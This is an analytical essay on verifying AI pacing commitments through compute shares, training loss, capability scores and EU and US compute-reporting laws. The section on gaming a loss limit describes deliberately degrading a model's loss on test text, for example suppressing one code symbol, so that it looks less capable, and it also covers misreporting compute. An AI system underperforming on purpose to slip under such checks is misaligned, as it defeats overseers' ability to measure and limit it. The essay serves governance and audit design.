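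Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will do work on computing power outside the company or put capabilities work in the wrong category. Both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. Staff who know that only one category is limited will tend to describe their projects as belonging to another, and a company may come to rely on outside suppliers for work it would once have done itself. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither, so that concealing either practice would require a false statement that someone could be punished for, rather than a vague omission. This helps less against executives who are prepared to lie, or against a group of employees who deceive their own leadership, and Dean and Larsen still list both as risks.

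### Shares and absolute amounts

An accurate report of shares could still mislead a rival about the pace of development, because promise B doesn't limit absolute amounts of compute. A company that cuts its capabilities share from 60% to 30% while doubling its total compute keeps the promise but uses as much compute for capabilities as before.

Fleets are growing fast enough that a fixed capabilities share would allow substantially more capabilities compute within months. You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power grows at the same rate as spending, Anthropic would have to cut a 60% capabilities share to 15% over a year to keep the amount of capabilities compute constant, and OpenAI would have to cut a 60% share to 20%. If a developer in Anthropic's position cut its share to 15% immediately and kept it there, its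 capabilities compute would fall to a quarter of the original amount and return to that amount a year later. Without the limit, the developer would by then be using four times as much.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to prepare a more durable policy. AI Futures Project had earlier identified a related weakness: a cap set at a constant share adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least useful. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures researchers elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap with a rule that companies use only older models for AI research. They expect the cap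 to slow progress immediately and the rule to have a larger effect in the long run.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes that companies shift compute and staff from automated AI research to uses such as serving customers and building applications, but only after that research passes a risk threshold. Rivals would still need allocation reports from before the threshold to tell how much a company had moved.

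An agreement could cap the absolute amount of compute a company uses for capabilities research, in H100-equivalent hours, rather than the share. Buying more chips would not loosen this cap, but the cap would be harder to negotiate. A 30% limit allows a company with two million chips four times as much compute for capabilities research as one with 500,000, so it preserves the larger company's advantage. An equal absolute cap would remove that advantage, so the larger company would have little reason to accept it.

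Companies could at least publish their total chip-hours next to the shares, which would also help with promise A. A developer that has the equivalent of a million H100s and reports 20% for capabilities can perform about 10^26 FLOP of capabilities work in two weeks at 40% utilisation. Even a single run that used all of this computing power would need about four weeks to reach promise A's limit. A rival could not work out any such bound from the 20% alone.

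## Training loss and capability scores as a check on compute figures

A developer could keep a promise to limit training compute and still build a much stronger model every year, because its methods keep improving. For this reason, OpenAI wants developers to report pretraining loss, which measures the result of training, while Anthropic prefers more direct measures of what models can do.

### Effective compute

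Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It is the number of operations a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some fixed reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP could build a model after one year that would previously have taken 6×10^26 FLOP, and after two years one that would have taken 3.6×10^27. Promise A's limit of 2×10^26 FLOP would double in effect in less than five months. To cancel out the gain, the parties would have to lower that limit to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP after the first year. Even during Anthropic's six-week delay, efficiency would rise by about 23%.

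How much a cap would allow depends on how the company measures efficiency. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates from its records of how the 2025 methods improve with scale that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3×10^25, or about 3.3.

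But some methods help more in larger runs. If the company used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the result might match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5×10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson is concerned with whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but a cap on run size also holds compute fixed, so the lower figure better indicates what a capped developer would gain. The sixfold estimate comes from years when runs were growing, so it may also be too high for a capped developer.

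Small experiments give a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. These runs were at least ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOP and used nothing that companies keep secret, so they can't show how much efficiency a frontier developer gains.

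Measured efficiency also depends on the test. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. It needed 48 times less to match the model on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on solutions to maths problems. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needed 47 times less on code but only 15 times less on maths. The run that matched DeepSeek's model on Magic's overall figure used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and roughly a thousandth of promise A's limit. A limit on effective compute would catch gains like this, but only if the parties agreed on the reference methods, the scale and the test.

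### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss measures the result of training directly, so evaluators don't have to estimate efficiency first. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. An evaluator gives the model some text, looks up the probability it assigned to each actual next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30, and one it was certain of adds nothing.

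*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for loss as a shared metric. It reports the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same data from OpenAI's own code, which was held out from their training. The loss values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct token (the geometric mean).

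| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small drops in loss compound over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

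Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on vast amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Some earlier evidence supports this. Du et al. (2024) found that pretraining loss predicts how well language models do on a range of tasks, regardless of model or dataset size. On some of those tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. A developer that knew where the next threshold lay could stop short of it, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities the 0.68–0.70 range will bring.

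Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a proposal for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set further limits in the same way.

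Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare between companies, has no clear connection to tests that people can act on, and misses progress made outside pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Researchers often fit past runs with a formula of this kind:

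loss = floor + *k* / (effective compute)^*a*

Compute estimates based on loss depend heavily on the floor. If *a* is 0.05, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 9,000 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 280 times as much with a floor of 0.3. OpenAI can narrow down the floor because it knows how much compute each run used, but its rivals have only the loss figures.

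### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding the company's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

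The difference matters for a limit because a developer starting from 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in about five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three to four years at the old one. The speed-up is surprising because, under the usual scaling formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as the product of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas all at once, and then had plenty of room to train larger models. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for a large run,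 which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but argues that any alternative has to be more convincing.

AI may also have begun to speed up the research. Or the data may be misleading, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI's test consists of code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

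Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would settle some of these questions but not others:

| Explanation | What compute figures would show | What else a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained much larger models | Compute rising enough to account for the fall in loss | The floor and scaling formula |
| A backlog of research came into use | A single jump in efficiency | Later models, to see whether the gains tail off |
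| AI is speeding up research | Efficiency rising faster and faster | Records of how much AI contributed to each advance |
| Training data contains more code | An apparent jump in efficiency | Loss on other kinds of text |
| The measurement is faulty | Nothing that identifies the fault | The test data and the method |

Davidson asks companies to publish how well new methods perform at a fixed amount of compute. This would help with the first two rows, because it separates the gains due to better methods from those due to bigger runs.

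All of this assumes that developers report their compute honestly, and loss alone is a poor test of that. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the model reaches a loss that would have taken 6×10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. The developer may have made a normal year's progress in its methods, or it may have used six times the compute it declared and broken promise A. A rival would need independent evidence about the methods or the hardware to tell which.

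Dated loss figures are more useful for promise C, which bans new pretraining runs before a set date. If the ban ended in January and a developer had a much better base model (one that has only been pretrained) by February, its rivals would have good reason to ask when the run began. The developer could answer that it had used more chips to finish early or had only continued an old run, but the checker would at least know which run to ask about.

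### Similar loss and very different abilities

Pretraining loss provides little information about how a model changes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from RL. The index appears to be the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates that frontier scores have recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at that rate.

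The mismatch is even clearer over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no more than slightly below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI would have had to give up GPT-4.5, which was larger, but could have built nearly everything else it released through 2025, including its first reasoning models.

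The LessWrong user nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, rather than from AI helping to build AI.

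In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would have slowed progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss himself, on text newer than any of the models' training data, and fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss.

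The line fits the data well, and Ivanov got much the same answer with web text, code and other material, which is some evidence that OpenAI's results don't depend on its use of code. But 19 models is a small sample, and the best closed models may behave differently. The estimate also comes from a time when nobody was limiting loss. Under a limit, developers would move people and chips into post-training, so Ivanov treats a halving of progress as the most a limit could achieve.

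Loss can also fall faster without capability scores rising faster. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026. In a note dated 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. If the skill improves more slowly while loss falls faster, scores may not speed up. METR calls this a possible explanation and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

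### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Techkoll, he argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, since large-scale RL has greatly raised capability scores with almost no change in loss.

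The other drawbacks Lorica summarises concern how developers would respond. Companies would have a reason to get as much as possible out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods to use once the limit is lifted.

Kaplan's aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and training loss bears on that only indirectly. The measures Anthropic published in September, such as AI's share of the company's research, bear on it more directly. Before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete metric. The complaint had some force, because a rival can't check a promise about capability until somebody chooses the test and the score.

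Outsiders can run capability tests once a model is on sale, but normally only the developer can measure the loss of a closed base model. Even so, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains are such a large part of AI progress.

### Gaming a loss limit and storing up progress

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but a loss limit would give them a reason to do badly, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

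A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, and the developer trains it to avoid one common code symbol that makes up 1% of the test tokens. If the probability the model gives that symbol where it occurs falls from 50% to one in a million, its average loss rises by 0.13, to 0.81. Measured by loss, this undoes ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, but the model may be almost as useful as before.

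To catch this, Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and datasets. The auditors might also train the model a little more to bring out abilities the developer had hidden, which would quickly restore a missing symbol. Some cases would remain doubtful, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, to change how it splits text into tokens, or to use data that happens to worsen loss in a way that is hard to undo.

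In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to worsen a model's loss while barely harming its useful abilities. He would rather limit compute for AI research or delay the use of new models. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics are even easier to game, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

Stored-up progress is harder to prevent through audits, because developers can accumulate it without cheating. While a loss limit is in force, researchers can keep discovering better methods without using them in a frontier run. If efficiency grew sixfold during a one-year limit, a developer could afterward train a model with six times the effective compute on the same chips and return close to its original path. Before the limit ended, the developer could also use the new methods to reach the permitted loss with a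 sixth of the compute and use the rest for RL. Someone could also steal the methods and use them immediately.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing down leaves some capacity for faster progress later. Under a limit on the share of compute for capabilities work, for example, a company can later switch chips back to that work. The delay does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and there may be no burst if the parties loosen the limit gradually. They would still prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

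They are also unsure how much a loss limit would restrain post-training. Existing base models may already be good enough for a developer to build a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, and that system could probably build smarter ones despite the limit. Even so, they conclude that the proposal would help as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. It would set a first standard that the parties could tighten, and they expect egregious gaming to be discovered. Their conclusion seems right if the alternative is no limit, but less so if companies treated a loss limit as a substitute for limits on RL and research.

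### Comparing the loss of two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a loss curve, but the curves don't show which company's models predict text better, partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token.

Take a file of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 characters) and two models that predict it equally well, each with a total loss of 200 over the whole file:

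| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Company B would breach a limit of 0.70 per token, but company A would not. Measuring per byte removes the difference, and Magic and Ivanov both correct for tokens in their comparisons. Davidmanheim reports that people at OpenAI quickly said such an adjustment was not hard.

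The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Its vocabulary is about twice as large, which tends to produce fewer tokens from the same text. That would raise the loss per token and hide some real improvement in the flat part of the curve.

The two companies also use different test data. A company's own code resembles what its models trained on, so a model may predict it unusually well without being better in general. METR therefore compares only the shapes of the curves. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling steadily while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

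Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. If it contained text newer than any model's training data and every developer reported loss per byte, the numbers would at least measure the same thing. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a developer with access to it could train its model to do badly on those passages. An independent party would also need to run the test inside each company, on the base model, because post-training changes how a model predicts text.

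A shared test would still not produce a neutral ranking. Magic's results show that one model can have a large lead over another on code and a much smaller one on maths, so the choice of test material would favour some companies. Patel and Han used ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks instead of comparing loss, because their models had trained on different datasets. For a pacing commitment, the choice of material matters less if each company's limit is relative to its own earlier models on the same test. Mowshowitz thinks that comparison is the most important one to begin with.

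### Compute spent at use

Neither training compute nor pretraining loss accounts for the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts and choose the best, or keep working for days, without any change to its weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that measured capability rises with the amount of compute a model uses during a task.

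The invented model from earlier, with 200 billion active parameters, uses 4×10^11 FLOP for every token it writes. An agent that writes 100 million tokens on one hard problem therefore uses 4×10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 8.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the model. Even a hundred times as many tokens would use less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. A million such problems, at 100 million tokens each, would take 4×10^25 FLOP, nearly half as much as training. If the problems were experiments in AI research, this work could considerably speed up development of the next model without changing the declared training total or the loss.

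Capability scores also depend on how much compute the model is allowed to use during the test. Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model because one allowed it ten times as many tokens, and a developer near a capability limit would prefer the smaller allowance. To make the scores a usable check, the parties would have to fix the compute allowed per task, or publish scores at several compute levels so that a rival could see whether they were still rising.

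## Compute reports required by law

Some laws require developers to count the compute used to train their largest models, while publishing a loss curve or a capability score is voluntary. The European Union requires developers to report the total to a regulator. California uses the total to decide which models and companies fall under its safety rules, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, which gives some reason to trust the figures, but rivals see very little of what a company files.

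### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across the European market. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the class.

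The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what goes into the total. They don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with these examples:

| Computation | Counted? |
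|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the weights, in pretraining or later | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers | No |
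| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

In several places these rules are stricter than those Erben and colleagues proposed in a study for the Commission's research centre. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the guidelines count all 100, while the study's proposal would count ten at most. The guidelines also seem to close the loophole for models made by combining others. A model built from five others of 1.9×10^26 FLOP each would count as at least 9.5×10^26 FLOP, while the study's proposal would count only the largest of the five.

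Providers can estimate compute from the chips or from the model's architecture, and they count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The guidelines accept a reported figure if, in the provider's best judgement, the actual compute is within 30% of it. This is looser than the 5% and 20% allowances discussed earlier. A developer that reports 2.0×10^26 FLOP, promise A's limit, could have used as much as 2.6×10^26. A checker could be sure that the developer had kept the promise only if the reported figure was about 1.5×10^26 or less.

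The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Because companies set aside chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, so a notification may be due before then. The notification gives the total in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated or estimated it.

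The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

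### When a modified model counts as new

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. If Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining, as Nesov guesses, the two count as one model, and Anthropic has to add their compute together.

Counting this way prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting a long run into small ones. But the duty to notify arises when a model meets the threshold, so further training doesn't appear to trigger another notification. A developer could report 9×10^25 FLOP, keep training the same weights for a year, and pass promise A's limit without filing a new figure. The Act would require it to update its technical documentation, including the computing resources and time used in training, but the Commission's AI Office sees that documentation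 only when it asks.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines, the hypothetical model from the counting section has a training compute of 1.08×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 3.6×10^25 FLOP. A company that used 1.5×10^25 FLOP for extra training would be well below it.

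If the second company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The same modification is then more than four times the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. Other companies therefore have a practical reason to want developers' compute totals, apart from any interest in pacing.

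### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

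When a frontier developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in those assessments. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, and every three months or so they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include the amount of training compute.

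New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment in March brought it close to SB 53, with the same threshold and the same treatment of fine-tuning and RL. The amendment removed three provisions that would have given outsiders more information. These defined large developers by what they spent on compute, covered models distilled from a frontier model, and required a yearly independent audit with a redacted public report.

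New York added one filing requirement that California lacks. Every two years, large developers must submit a statement of their corporate names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Rivals would learn from the list only that a company works on frontier models, which they presumably already know.

Both states have ways to ask for more. Cooley notes that New York's new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it may be able to demand compute totals without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Under SB 53, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition, and whether a developer can know this before training starts. Outsiders can't easily verify that a model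 meets the current definition, because it depends on training compute, which developers don't have to publish.

### The federal rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023 and in force for a little over a year, required companies to tell the US government about any current or planned training run that would use more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model weights and what they found when red-teaming their models. A separate rule covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of a hundred thousand H100s, whatever their owners used them for. The cluster rule was more relevant to rivals worried about hidden runs, because a list of clusters limits how much training a company can do in secret.

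President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used 10^26 operations as the threshold for the models it controlled. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. When New York amended its law in March 2026, Congress had still not passed a statute on frontier models, and the White House was urging it to override the states' laws. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September contains no provision on computing power and creates no legal duty.

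### The invented model under each definition

The invented model used 6×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.2×10^25 for RL updates, 1.6×10^25 to generate RL attempts, and 2×10^25 for text written by a larger teacher model. In the table, the teacher's text is assumed to be private.

| Rule | Threshold | Total under the rule (FLOP) | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 1.08×10^26 | Yes |
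| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 7.2×10^25 to 8.8×10^25 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | 7.2×10^25 to 8.8×10^25 | No |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | 10^26 and $100 million, or distillation from such a model | 7.2×10^25 to 8.8×10^25 | Probably |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | 7.2×10^25 to 8.8×10^25 | No |

The model passes the EU's threshold on pretraining alone. The American totals are ranges because it isn't clear whether generating attempts counts as part of RL. The state laws don't mention synthetic data either, and Epoch AI points out that the 2023 order omitted it. If a court decided that the teacher's text belonged to the original training run, the total would rise to 9.2×10^25, or to 1.08×10^26 with the RL attempts included, and only the higher total would make the model a frontier model in both states.

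Even without the teacher's text, a small change would make the unclear wording matter. If the developer continued pretraining on another 20 trillion tokens, using 2.4×10^25 FLOP, the total would be 9.6×10^25 without the attempts and 1.12×10^26 with them. The developer could choose the reading that kept the model outside the law without anyone else knowing it had made a choice.

The original RAISE Act would probably have covered the smaller student model because it learned from the output of a frontier model. The teacher qualifies as a frontier model because its 3×10^26 FLOP of pretraining would cost around $420 million at the prices used earlier. Under the amended law, only the teacher is a frontier model.

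Kaplan's announcement suggests that real models fall below the American threshold too. His figure includes post-training, much as California's total does, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 are apparently not frontier models under SB 53, even though some were among the most capable in the world at release. Anthropic still publishes long model cards, but the law doesn't seem to require them for those models.

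### What rivals can learn from the filings

The EU's notification is the only one of these filings that contains a compute total, and the Act requires the Commission to keep business secrets confidential. The public gets a list of the models in the systemic-risk class. A listed model usually used more than 10^25 FLOP, but a rival can't use the list to check promise A, because that requires knowing that a model used less than 2×10^26 FLOP.

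The regulator itself is better placed, because it holds totals that different companies have counted under one set of rules and can ask for the working behind them. A company also has reason to report its total accurately, since the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, several times the $280 million or so that a run at promise A's limit would cost. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York will cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer could treat fines of that size as part of the cost of the run.

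California's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own published framework. A false compute total in a blog post might not fall into either category. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer could get around this by writing a pacing promise into its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Breaking the promise or lying about it would then be illegal. Dean and Larsen similarly propose starting with these frameworks for their allocation reports. But a company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A cluster of 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach promise A's limit in 29 days, so a developer could drop the promise and finish the run before its rivals learned of the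 change.

Employees are another possible source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Cooley notes that New York's amendment removed the equivalent protections from the RAISE Act.

The EU's early notification could help verify promise C, which bans new pretraining runs before a set date. Readers of Amodei's announcement wondered whether Anthropic had ever planned to start its next pretraining run before January. A notification dated before the delay would show that the company was already planning a run of a given size. It wouldn't show when the run was due to start, because companies report the amount of compute under the guidelines, not the starting date. The duties also apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a developer that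 trains a model purely for its own research may have nothing to notify. These laws help least with promise B, because none of them requires a company to disclose how it divides its computing power.

Anyone who obtained filings from several jurisdictions would also have to account for their different rules. The hypothetical developer would tell the Commission that its model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP and could tell California that it took less than 10^26. Both statements would be honest, but a suspicious rival could easily think they contradicted each other.

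### Compute as a first filter

Lawmakers chose compute thresholds to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and the best-known defence of the thresholds supports only that use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. But a company can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training, cloud providers can help to check it, and small firms that can't afford large runs are spared the reporting requirements. Capability tests track risk better, but they can't be run before a model is trained.

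On this view, crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could also require precautions at the threshold if they were willing to lift them later. Promise A relies more on the threshold, because compute alone determines whether a run may go ahead.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that research on how models improve with scale measures pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also thought it impractical to measure again after each of many rounds of fine-tuning. Their argument about size is now weak, since RL adds 47% to pretraining compute in the invented model and equals it in Grok 4's chart. The EU and both states include post-training, which is now clearly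 the better choice, though it requires the repeated measurements that Heim and Koessler thought impractical.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real difficulties but misrepresents the existing rules and the purpose of thresholds. They agree that better methods will weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

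Since then, the evidence has favoured Hooker's argument that compute thresholds become obsolete. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that needed that much compute then would need about 5×10^22 FLOP three years later, which is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The true rate may be much lower, but at any plausible rate the threshold no longer marks the level of capability it did in 2023.

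The EU has also been slow to adjust the threshold. Reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments to the Act took effect in July, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not affect the threshold.

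The compute threshold is hard to set partly because it could reasonably be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower it as better methods make dangerous abilities possible with less compute. But they would raise it if the models it covers turn out to be fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small companies within its scope. The EU's threshold now covers so many models that it no longer singles out the most advanced ones, while the American threshold misses some models that were at the frontier on release.

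### How many models will cross the thresholds

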